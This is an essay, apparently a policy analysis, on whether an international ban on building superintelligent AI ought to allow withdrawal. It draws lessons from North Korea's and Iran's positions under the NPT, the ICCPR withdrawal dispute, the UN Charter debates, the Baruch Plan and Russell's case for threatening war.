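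Catching up with a paused rival also takes much less progress than building ASI. In one run of the model, the leader observes a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats and overtakes it. The leader is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, less than four months after restarting. But it recovers its lead by resuming development, so the ban has still ended. A government could accept that outcome if it mainly feared losing to a rival, but not if it feared ASI itself.

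### How one exit can lead to others

Some of the remaining members may prefer to leave too, though the timing condition assumes that they want to save the ban as a group. One reason Scher and colleagues give for making withdrawal difficult is that if one country leaves to race towards superintelligence, others might follow.

Whether other states follow the first one out depends on how many departures each will tolerate. Suppose five states could build ASI and one leaves for domestic reasons. If a second state will leave once one has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on, all five end up outside the ban. If the second state would wait until two had gone, no other state leaves. The outcome can depend on how many departures a single government will tolerate, so outsiders would find a cascade hard to predict.

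States may also leave because they expect others to. Forethought argues that a project able to complete a secret intelligence explosion within a week could gain a decisive lead, which tempts anyone who fears such a project to start first. Even a false rumour of such a project might be enough to make a state start its own.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty broke down more slowly. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced only in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. States had six years to adjust because a few extra missiles were unlikely to decide the contest between them. A state that expected its rival to have ASI within a year could not wait that long.

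Drafters face a trade-off over the length of the notice period. Finke chose four months so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, which gives members longer to contain a departing state but also holds compliant members back while an outsider advances. A short notice period suits members who expect the ban to fail, but it also speeds up a cascade of withdrawals.

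A departure that the other members could have contained can end the ban if they leave too. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. Forethought doubts that China would do this after an American violation, because China would lose its own data centres in return and the Americans would keep their head start. China might race instead. If the states that were supposed to enforce the ban join the race, nobody acts against the violator, so no notice period is long enough.

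The size of the first defector's advantage therefore matters a great deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. By that standard, it favours agreements with strong verification, which would make it hard for a defector to build a large lead. The other states would then have less to fear from staying in the agreement a little longer.

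### Which departures matter

One objection to premise 2 is that most states could not build ASI. Chad or Paraguay could leave the ban without bringing it closer. Astral Codex Ten says that all the companies and factories that can design or make AI chips are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on them, and doubts that anyone else could do much with AI alone. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the central component of most AI chips. According to Forethought, before the deal in Plan A the United States has 80% of the world's computing power, China has 8%, and all other countries together have 12%. These shares are assumptions of the scenario, but they fit the concentration of the industry.

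China is the only country close to the American frontier. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026, close to Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the next competitor is a couple of years behind, which seems to conflict with the view that no third country could do much. Access to chips probably explains the difference. A third country could catch up if it could keep buying chips, but would find it very hard if Washington and Beijing together controlled the supply.

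Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give every state a better starting point. They include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both trained above the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could take such models back, so they cap further training at 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100 chips running at half capacity, with a low-precision number format that doubles their speed, would reach that cap in about ten weeks. A poor state with $500,000 could therefore break the rule, but it would still have far less computing power than went into today's best systems.

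Secret projects face a similar shortage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms could shorten that time. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic expects researchers to discover and publish a method that makes modest hardware sufficient. Another participant thinks that tight limits on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research continued. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden advances needing far less computing power than the frontier have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about a ban meant to last decades.

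The objection is therefore right that some departures would not defeat the ban. Departures by the United States and China would matter most today. Places that control a stage of chip production, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, come next. They are unlikely to build ASI themselves, but could supply somebody who would. Rich countries with large data centres on their territory also matter, since a government that left could seize the chips inside. More countries could become important later. In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China hold 45% of the world's computing power by 2040. A small state's exit would matter mainly if the state hosted a foreign project or if its exit convinced a larger state that the ban was collapsing.

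With so few capable states, the ban has fewer ways to fail, as the earlier calculation with two states instead of ten suggests. But the United States and China, whose departures would do the most damage, are also the hardest to coerce. Both have nuclear weapons, as well as vetoes in the Security Council and the draft's Executive Council. In theory, air strikes may be quick enough to contain a breakout by either country, but the attacker would risk a nuclear war.

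## North Korea, Iran and withdrawal from the nuclear treaty

North Korea is the standard example for premise 1, that any state determined to build a banned technology can leave a treaty that allows withdrawal. It joined the NPT, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. But it had probably broken the treaty's rules long before it left, and the other members had years to respond. Iran has the same right to leave and has not used it, yet Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026.

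### The bargain behind Article X

Article X.1 of the NPT lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The drafters took this wording from the 1963 test-ban treaty and added two duties. A departing state must also notify the Security Council and explain what those events are.

*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) compares the two texts and assumes that the drafters made both additions on purpose. It cites Mohammed Shaker, who wrote the most exhaustive analysis of the clause. In Shaker's view, the additions slow a hasty exit but leave the basic right to withdraw intact.

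Both additions met resistance. Brazil did not want the Council involved, partly because some of its members might not belong to the treaty. Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons because it considered the reasons a matter for the departing government alone. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate, whom Bunn and Timerbaev quote, argued that the other parties should hear the reasons from the departing state itself. Neither delegate claimed that the treaty would let the Council refuse a withdrawal.

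The withdrawal clause also helped win over countries that might otherwise have stayed out. West Germany and Italy relied on NATO for protection and worried that it might dissolve. They wanted to keep open the option of a shared European nuclear force, and they disliked promising to go without nuclear weapons forever while the existing nuclear powers made no matching promise to disarm. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the drafters had these two countries particularly in mind when they wrote the clause and limited the treaty's first term to 25 years. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify leaving.

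West Germany and Italy both ratified the treaty in 1975. Neither has left or built a bomb, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Both countries had far more industry and expertise than North Korea, and they might have refused to join a treaty that didn't allow withdrawal.

Other governments asked for broader grounds for withdrawal. Burma wanted a right to leave if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Nigeria proposed one for a state whose security suffered because a neighbour had refused to join. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators mostly imagined a law-abiding state leaving because another state had cheated or had acquired weapons outside the treaty. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a state that left without provocation. The drafters of an AI ban could make the same mistake. A supreme-interests clause suits a state responding to another's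 breakout, but a state planning its own breakout could invoke it just as easily.

### North Korea's exit, from 1985 to 2006

North Korea's nuclear programme began with Soviet help, including training for its engineers in the 1950s and a small research reactor in the 1960s. The Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join the NPT in 1985, but North Korea did not accept inspections until 1992. By then it could refine its own uranium, and at Yongbyon it had built a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, one of the two materials used in bombs.

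IAEA inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to visit other sites nearby, and North Korea refused. When the agency's board supported the inspectors, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it was withdrawing from the treaty. It cited Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise, and the inspectors' alleged bias.

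The treaty still bound North Korea during the three-month notice period, but the country did not offer to admit any inspectors. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to cooperate, but China would not support ordering it to stay in the treaty. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended its notice after talks with American diplomats in New York.

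The United States came closest to using force a year later. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence about its earlier plutonium production. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. At the White House in June, Defense Secretary William Perry and his aides presented President Clinton with a case for force. During the discussion, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, would negotiate. Clinton held off, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

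North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993. Perry became defense secretary in February 1994, and Carter visited North Korea that June. North Korea was therefore still a party to the NPT, with its withdrawal on hold, when the United States considered attacking it. Bunn and Timerbaev treat the 1993 and 1994 crises as one and mistakenly place Carter's call shortly before the suspension.

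The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002. American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which offers another route to a bomb, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

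The NPT has no provision for pausing a notice of withdrawal. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new one and could not have left before April 2003. Drafters of an AI ban could close this loophole with a sentence requiring any state that suspends or revokes its notice to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. Otherwise, a state could use up all but the last day of the period during one crisis, then leave later with only a day's warning to the other members.

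The UN Security Council did not order North Korea to return to the treaty in 2003. China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order. That August, North and South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began the Six-Party Talks. On 9 October 2006, with the talks stalled, North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb.

Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and follow the rules that apply to NPT parties. The resolution also banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods, and nuclear and missile equipment, but it did not authorise force. North Korea disobeyed and had carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

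### Whether North Korea left lawfully

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that North Korea's stated reasons never satisfied Article X. The Team Spirit military exercise was not an extraordinary event, because American and South Korean forces had exercised together many times without prompting a withdrawal. It also did not concern the spread of nuclear weapons, since the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Even if the exercise had justified leaving in 1993, it could hardly do so ten years later.

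North Korea had an answer to part of this, because it described Team Spirit as a rehearsal for nuclear war. Bunn and Timerbaev doubt that biased inspections would relate to the treaty's subject matter, but the connection is closer than they suggest, because inspections are how the parties check that nobody is building a bomb. It is much harder to see how a few biased inspectors could endanger a country's supreme interests.

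In 2003 North Korea gave reasons that sounded more serious. It complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. But Bunn and Timerbaev point out that those reasons were not in the 1993 notice. North Korea had to either rely on the old notice and its weak reasons, or give a new notice with better reasons and wait three months.

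Deciding who judges the grounds for withdrawal is harder, since the clause leaves the decision to the departing state. Nielsen and Simpson think the Council may review and criticise that state's grounds but cannot veto the exit. Bunn and Timerbaev go further, arguing that the Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatened international peace.

These positions are closer than they look, because the power that Bunn and Timerbaev describe comes from the UN Charter, not the NPT. In Resolution 1718, for example, the Security Council ordered North Korea to follow the treaty's rules again without ruling on whether its reasons for withdrawing were good enough.

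Bunn and Timerbaev object that when the United States described withdrawal as a sovereign right in 2005, it contradicted the position its own negotiators had taken in the 1960s. The United States had a reason to defend a broad right to leave, since it had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 under a similar clause.

The United States still wanted withdrawal to have consequences. At the 2005 review conference, it urged the UN Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal, and it wanted departing states to remain accountable for earlier violations. Other governments suggested attaching conditions to equipment that a departing state had acquired as a member. The conference agreed on none of these ideas.

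The parties have not settled whether North Korea is still a member. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, called on it to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that the treaty still bound it. The UN's usual count of 191 parties includes North Korea. The dispute has had little practical effect because North Korea behaves as a non-party.

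### How much the exit clause mattered

North Korea was suspected of cheating before both of its moves to leave the treaty. Inspectors found a discrepancy in its plutonium while it was still a party, and when they demanded further inspections, it gave notice of withdrawal. In 2002, three months before the actual withdrawal, American officials accused North Korea of having a uranium enrichment program. A treaty with no exit clause would have made its later work on a bomb a clearer breach, but would not have given anyone access to the closed sites.

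The clause did not prevent the Council from acting either. It had the same powers under the Charter before, during and after the notice period, but its permanent members disagreed about using them. Bunn and Timerbaev think that in 1993 China wanted to push the United States into direct talks. They acknowledge that the five permanent members never published their discussions, so China's motives remain partly a guess. Force was also unattractive because Seoul, South Korea's capital, is within range of North Korean artillery.

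The other governments had plenty of time to respond to North Korea's withdrawal, but they had no response that all of them were willing to carry out. Almost 45 months passed between the announcement of January 2003 and the first nuclear test, and more than 13 years between the first notice of withdrawal and the test. This far exceeded any reasonable estimate of the time needed, so the timing condition for containing a departure was met. The three months of notice missing in 2003 made no noticeable difference.

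The treaty's withdrawal clause probably influenced North Korea's diplomacy more than its progress towards a bomb. Its 1993 notice of withdrawal helped it get direct talks with the United States, which it had long wanted, and the threat to complete the withdrawal gave it bargaining power for the next ten years. After 2003 it could also argue that its weapons programme broke no treaty. But the notice also gave other governments a deadline, and the talks held before that deadline led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal.

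North Korea therefore confirms premise 1 in its narrow form, because it announced its departure and nobody made it return. Its case is weak evidence that forbidding withdrawal would have kept it from getting a bomb. The comparison with an AI ban is imperfect, since the NPT survived North Korea's bomb. Parties to an AI ban might have months instead of years, and a dispute like the one in the Security Council could last that long.

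### Iran, attacked while still a party

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. A deal in 2015 suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The deal collapsed after the United States left it in 2018, and Britain, France and Germany brought the UN sanctions back in 2025.

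Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran by that time. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and American bombers joined in nine days later. At the time, Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Israel called its attack a pre-emptive defence against an Iranian bomb, which Iran denied it was building.

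In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Iran objected that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors have since visited undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed ones. The IAEA reported in September 2026 that it could not verify the condition of the bombed sites or the nuclear material there.

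A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the fighting and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement. That period ended on 17 August, and Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) described the fate of the talks as unclear after further clashes.

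The war also divided the NPT's members at their review conference in New York, which ran from late April to 22 May. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on this wording. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption.

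The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after Russia blocked agreement in 2022 and the United States did so in 2015. In the last round of talks, Viet also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. The members were left without agreed language on either North Korea, which had left the treaty, or Iran, which was under attack. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that Viet had warned that the treaty could lose its credibility if another conference failed, although in June he still found some common ground.

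The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. Russia and China, which can veto Council resolutions, had also backed North Korea in 2003. Israel and the United States attacked Iran without a resolution, so the vetoes could not stop them.

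Iranian politicians responded to the referral by discussing leaving the NPT. On 20 September a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, submitted a withdrawal bill under the fastest legislative procedure, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had ruled out leaving. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could harm Iran further.

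The government has kept open the threat of leaving the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision depended on American behaviour and that Iran still observed a religious decree against nuclear weapons by its late Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. He later warned that Iran might leave if the attacks resumed. By mid-November a new full-scale attack looked less likely after the American midterm elections, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), but the debate in Tehran continued.

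At a press conference on 23 November 2026, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to withdraw (Sputnik, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026). Parliament was still considering withdrawal. President Trump had just said that he had discussed preventing an Iranian bomb with the Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. Baghaei answered that Iran would consult Moscow and Beijing but make its own decisions about its security.

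If Iran gave notice, it would have a much stronger case under Article X than North Korea had. Attacks on inspected nuclear facilities by two nuclear-armed states are extraordinary, they concern the treaty's subject matter, and they plainly threaten Iran's security. Opponents could reply that Iran helped cause the crisis through its own violations. But the clause does not exclude a state that has broken the rules, and it leaves the first judgement to the withdrawing state.

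A lack of legal grounds is therefore unlikely to be what keeps Iran in the treaty. Bakhshayesh Ardestani's comments suggest a more practical reason. Withdrawing before Iran had a bomb would announce an intention to build one and give its enemies at least three months to strike. Staying in also lets Iran use the threat to leave as a bargaining tool, and makes it easier for Russia and China to defend Iran's position. These motives are inferred from public statements, and Iran's leaders may have others.

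### The right to leave and exposure to force

Past cases include all four combinations of whether a state had the right to leave a treaty and whether others attacked it, so that right did not determine whether a state was attacked. The dilemma recognizes only two of these combinations, because it pairs a right to withdraw with a leaky ban and a prohibition on withdrawal with force.

| | Other states used force | Other states did not use force |
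|---|---|---|
| **The state had a right to leave** | Iran, a party to the NPT, in 2025 and 2026 | North Korea, after announcing its exit from the NPT in 2003 |
| **The state had no right to leave** | Iraq, under the disarmament orders that the Security Council issued in 1991 | North Korea, after trying to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997 |

The two cases in the bottom row fit less exactly than the NPT cases. Iraq's duties came from the Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War, not from a treaty it had freely joined, and it could not withdraw from them. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, after it had stopped cooperating with inspectors, and invaded in 2003 on the ground that it was hiding banned weapons, but they found no stockpiles. The rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has no exit clause, and the UN told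 North Korea that it could not leave without the consent of every other party. Nobody considered going to war over North Korea's membership, because it mattered little to other countries' security.

We cannot measure from four cases how much a right to withdraw changes the risk of attack, because the states differed in many other ways, including their neighbours, their allies and how close they were to a bomb. The table shows only that the right to leave does not by itself determine whether a state is attacked. Other governments seem to have cared more about how dangerous the state was and how much harm they would suffer if they attacked it. Israel and the United States could hurt Iran at a risk they were willing to accept, whereas a war with North Korea would have put Seoul in danger from the first day.

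Even with an exit clause, the parties to an AI ban would still have to decide whether to use force. They might bomb a state that had left lawfully, as MIRI's draft would permit if that state were developing ASI, or attack a member they suspected of cheating. If the departing state had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, they might do nothing, as happened after North Korea's exit.

Attacking a member also makes membership look less valuable. Baghaei complained in October that Iran had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had still suffered military attack and the assassination of its scientists, according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). He also maintained that Iran had always met its obligations, which the IAEA's board disputes. A government that accepted his account would conclude that joining such a treaty exposes its facilities to inspection without protecting them from bombs. To keep governments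 from drawing that conclusion about an AI ban, its parties would need to show that members who complied were safer than states that left.

Force can also make a ban harder to verify. Inspectors regularly measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium before the strikes of June 2025, but more than a year later they could not confirm its condition. An attack on a monitored data centre could create the same problem for an AI ban. If the government then expelled the inspectors, the other parties would lose track of any chips that survived.

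## Treaties that do not allow withdrawal

Premise 3 of the dilemma is that a treaty that forbids withdrawal can hold an unwilling state only by force. The NPT is not a test of this premise, because it allows withdrawal. Better evidence comes from a human rights treaty with no exit clause, a failed American plan to control atomic energy, and a federation that went to war to keep its members.

"Forbidding withdrawal" can mean three things. The other parties may treat an exit as having no legal effect, so that the state keeps all its duties whatever it announces. They may punish the exit, with anything from trade sanctions to war. Or they may physically prevent it. A government can always send notice that it is leaving, so prevention in practice means stopping the state from acting as if it had left, by seizing or destroying its facilities or taking over its territory. Preventing a determined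 state from leaving always requires force. Punishing it requires force only if the other parties go beyond economic and diplomatic penalties, and declaring the exit void requires only a written reply.

### An exit with no legal effect

North Korea joined the human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1981. Its members must report regularly to the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts. By August 1997 North Korea's second report was nearly ten years late, despite 17 reminders (Evatt 1998, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*). On 21 August another UN expert body voted 13 to 9 to criticise the country's human rights record and ask for the report. North Korea had warned that it would leave the covenant if the resolution passed, and two days after the vote its foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General to announce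 its withdrawal.

The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) reproduces the correspondence. The foreign minister called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule could restrict. He complained of a joint American and South Korean military exercise, as North Korea had in its 1993 notice under the NPT. In a second letter, North Korea said it had no difficulty with the covenant itself but wanted the resolution declared void.

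The UN's lawyers answered that North Korea could not leave the covenant. They applied the Vienna Convention's presumption against leaving a treaty that has no exit clause, and found nothing to rebut it. The covenant's negotiators had put an exit clause in an optional protocol drafted at the same time, and a 1965 convention against racial discrimination also had one. The lawyers concluded that the negotiators had deliberately left such a clause out of the covenant. North Korea could therefore leave only if all of the other parties, about 140 of them, agreed. Helfer reports that Denmark wrote to refuse its consent.

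The UN Human Rights Committee took a stricter position in *General Comment 26 (61)*. It reasoned that the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights belong to the people living in a country, so their government cannot take them away by leaving the covenant. It concluded that international law does not permit a party to withdraw, and it made no exception for cases where the other parties consent.

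The argument from omission would apply well to an AI ban. Most large arms-control treaties have an exit clause, so a court would probably assume that drafters who left one out did so deliberately. The committee's argument about rights would be harder to apply, because an AI ban would regulate a technology and would not normally give individuals rights against their own government.

North Korea partly complied. It sent the overdue report in March 2000 and took part in the committee's examination of it the next year. 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021) notes that North Korea's next report has been overdue since January 2004 and that it never formally took back its notice of withdrawal, and suggests that the country no longer considers itself a party. In the UN General Assembly's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of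 Korea* (2025), member states still counted North Korea as a party and condemned its torture, public executions and political prison camps. The UN kept North Korea's legal duties in place without force, but that did little for North Koreans.

The same rule worked much better on the Netherlands. In 1987 the committee decided two discrimination cases against it, which meant considerable changes to Dutch social security law. The government considered leaving the covenant, but dropped the idea after receiving legal advice that it could not. Evatt suggests that the high rank of treaties in Dutch law may have played a part. An AI ban would probably have some members like the Netherlands, tempted to leave but unwilling to break the law openly to do it. A no-exit rule could keep them in without any threat. However, the Dutch government only wanted to avoid some changes to its benefits system, and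 a state that hoped to build ASI would have far more at stake.

Treating an exit as void also gives the other parties more ways to respond peacefully, because a later training run is then a breach. Until the state complies, they may take countermeasures by suspending duties they owe it, including duties under other agreements, such as trade concessions. International law does not allow force as a countermeasure.

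### The League of Nations and the United Nations

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, allowed members to leave if they gave two years' notice and met all their existing obligations. Japan gave notice in March 1933, after the League had rejected its seizure of Manchuria. Germany followed that October and Italy in 1937. A ban on leaving would probably have made little difference, since Japan had taken Manchuria and Italy had conquered Ethiopia while they were still members.

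The governments that met in San Francisco in 1945 to found the United Nations had to decide whether to repeat the League's withdrawal clause. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960) describes their debate. Uruguay wanted compulsory membership for every state, with no right to leave. Other delegates objected that many countries might not ratify a permanent commitment, and that amendments to the Charter would bind members that had voted against them, except permanent members of the Security Council.

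During the drafting of the UN Charter, Ecuador proposed a written right to leave for a state that could not accept an amendment. The Soviet delegate supported this, arguing that keeping a state in by force would compromise the voluntary basis of the organisation. China's delegate thought there should be a door, but saw no need for "an impressive portal". The committee voted 24 to 19 against any mention of withdrawal in the Charter. It instead adopted a commentary that described continued cooperation as the members' highest duty, but added that the UN did not intend to compel a state to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave.

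Lawyers disagreed about whether members could leave. Hans Kelsen thought that the commentary had no legal force and that no member could leave. Hersch Lauterpacht thought that states kept the right to leave because they had never expressly given it up, and many other writers agreed that members could leave. The UN's lawyers later read the covenant's silence on withdrawal as a prohibition. The Charter is equally silent, but the main difference is that the delegates in San Francisco recorded what they meant.

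Indonesia announced its withdrawal from the UN Charter in January 1965 to protest Malaysia's election to the Security Council. Nobody tried to stop it, and the UN at first treated Indonesia as having left. In September 1966, after the army had sidelined President Sukarno, the new leadership sent a telegram saying that Indonesia would "resume full cooperation". The General Assembly's president invited its delegates back to their seats nine days later, according to the United Nations' *Indonesia*, a page on the country's membership.

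Indonesia did not have to reapply for UN membership. Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, explains that the UN acted on the idea that "the bond of membership" had never broken. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed a new application. Several communist states that had walked out of UN agencies in the 1950s returned in a similar way, and Helfer adds that they paid part of their missed dues. The parties to an AI ban could likewise treat a departure as a lapse in cooperation and make it easy for a new government to rejoin. But Indonesia's 20-month absence did the UN little harm, while a state that left an AI ban for that long might finish building ASI.

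### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a system of international control. An advisory group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, drafted the first version of the plan. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, and would spread the plants among several countries. The group proposed no penalties, but if a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and could start building their own bombs.

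Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that the treaty must provide swift and certain punishment for offences such as making a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect an offender. Seizing the plants was the obvious way to leave such a scheme, so Baruch was in effect proposing to punish withdrawal.

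His delegation also tried to avoid the Council altogether. In July it suggested that the treaty should define "armed attack" to include some steps that come before an atomic attack. States could then have used force against those steps in self-defence, without waiting for a vote. In December the commission adopted a softer sentence saying that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence.

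The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and each government would then punish offenders under its own laws. He refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union had joined the UN on the understanding that the other great powers could not outvote it on matters of war and peace, and it expected the United States to command a majority in both the Council and the new authority. It also objected to foreign control of parts of its industry, and to the United States keeping its stockpile until the last stage of the plan.

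The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The dispute over punishment probably did not decide the outcome, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme and was unlikely to admit inspectors on any terms.

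Acheson nevertheless thought Baruch's addition had made a hard task harder. He thought the threat of punishment added nothing useful to the treaty, and that the Soviet Union would see it as an attempt to turn the UN into an anti-Soviet alliance. Baruch had left governments to negotiate the penalties, so they could have begun with economic ones. But if a great power ignored those, the next step was a world war, whether or not that power had a veto. A state that expects to be punished automatically also has good reason not to sign. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China each a veto in the Executive Council. This makes the treaty easier for them to accept, but leaves the parties with no agreed way to punish either country.

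### Russell's case for threatening war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was willing to accept the risk of war that Acheson saw in the plan. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that the United States and its allies should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He set out much of the case in his 1946 essay *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War*.

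Russell expected the Soviet Union to have its own bombs within a few years. He thought that without a world authority the two sides would then sooner or later fight a war that might end civilisation, whereas a war fought while only one side had the bomb would be terrible but survivable. He also thought the Soviet government would probably give way if the threat was serious, so no war would be needed.

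A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Let q be the chance that the other side defies the threat, W the harm of the war that follows, r the chance of a later catastrophe if nobody controls the weapon, and C the harm of that catastrophe. If control would remove the danger, whether the other side accepted it or lost the war, the threat causes less expected harm than doing nothing when

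q × W < r × C.

Suppose the later catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a war now. If r is 90%, as someone with Russell's views might have said, the threat is justified even if the other side is certain to defy it. If r is 5%, the threat is justified only when the chance of defiance is below 50%. For someone who fears that ASI will kill everyone, C is so large that even a small r can seem to justify almost any threat. But the inequality leaves out two important risks. The war might fail to secure control, and the threat might lead the other side to speed up its own project.

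There has been no nuclear war in the seventy-seven years since the first Soviet test, which is evidence that Russell's forecast was too confident, although some of the Cold War's crises may have ended well by luck. He gave up the idea once the Soviet Union could strike back, and later campaigned for Britain to abandon its own nuclear weapons. For some years he denied having proposed the threat, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it and said that he did not repent.

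His argument was about forcing a state to join rather than to stay, but premise 3 also needs an enforcer strong enough to win without unbearable losses. America's atomic monopoly lasted four years. Today nobody has a comparable advantage over either the United States or China, so a threat of this kind could work only against weaker states.

### The American union

In the winter and spring of 1860–61, eleven slaveholding states declared that they had left the United States. The Constitution neither allowed nor forbade secession. The federal government treated the declarations as void and, with the states that remained, prevented the exit by fighting a four-year war that killed an estimated 620,000 to 750,000 soldiers.

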